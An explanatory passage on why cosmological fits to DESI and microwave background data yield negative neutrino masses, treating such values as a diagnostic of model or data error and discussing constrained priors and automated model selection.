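The estimate improves when dark energy is allowed to change over time. In the last row of the table, it is compatible with the laboratory minimum, partly because it is 0.1 eV higher and partly because it is less certain. *When One-Parameter Dark Energy Makes Neutrinos Physical Again* (2026) traces the improvement to models with less dark energy in the past than the standard model assumes. *Negative neutrino mass or negative dark energy?* (2026) gets a similar improvement from dark energy that switches sign. *Cosmological preference for a positive neutrino mass at 2.7σ* (2025) adds further data on how matter bends light and claims evidence for a positive mass.

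Extra freedom in the model is not enough by itself to make the mass estimates positive. *Exploring the Limits* (2026) lets dark matter and dark energy interact, and its estimates stay between about −0.13 and −0.18 eV. DESI's later analysis, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), says only that changing dark energy can "partially resolve" the conflict between its distances and the background light. Cosmologists can infer from the negative mass that something in the data or the standard model is probably wrong, but they can't identify the error from it.

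### A diagnostic, not a measurement

None of this work claims that neutrinos have negative mass. Elbers and colleagues stress that a negative value would indicate an unidentified error or new physics that may be unrelated to neutrinos. *Neutrino mass constraints in the Schwarzschild-de Sitter black-hole dark energy model* (2026) calls a negative value "a diagnostic signal of model-dependent parameter compensation", meaning that the fitted mass shifts to make up for a mismatch elsewhere.

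The size of a negative estimate also depends on how researchers extend the model to negative masses, because physics doesn't determine how a negative mass would behave. The two definitions from 2024 gave −0.16 and −0.125 eV from similar data.

The diagnostic fit's other results are no safer to use. Allowing negative masses raises the estimated expansion rate of the universe from 68.4 to 68.9 kilometres per second per megaparsec and weakens the evidence that dark energy changes over time. Anyone who used these results would be relying on an impossible mass without mentioning it.

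A constrained model can sometimes expose the same fault. If the chemist's prior excludes negative concentrations and thirty readings average −1, the model will almost never simulate an average that low, so a posterior predictive check will fail. An estimate at its limit, like the neutrino mass estimate at zero, is another warning. But neither sign shows how far past the limit the estimate would go without the constraint, and someone who reads only the final estimate can easily miss both.

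The unconstrained fit is most dangerous in an automated search. With negative neutrino masses allowed, the best fit to DESI and cosmic microwave background data is 3.6 nats better than with the mass fixed at 0.06 eV, so a program that selected by fit alone would keep the physically impossible model. The unconstrained fit therefore needs to run separately, with its score excluded from the selection and its result sent to someone who can look for the fault.
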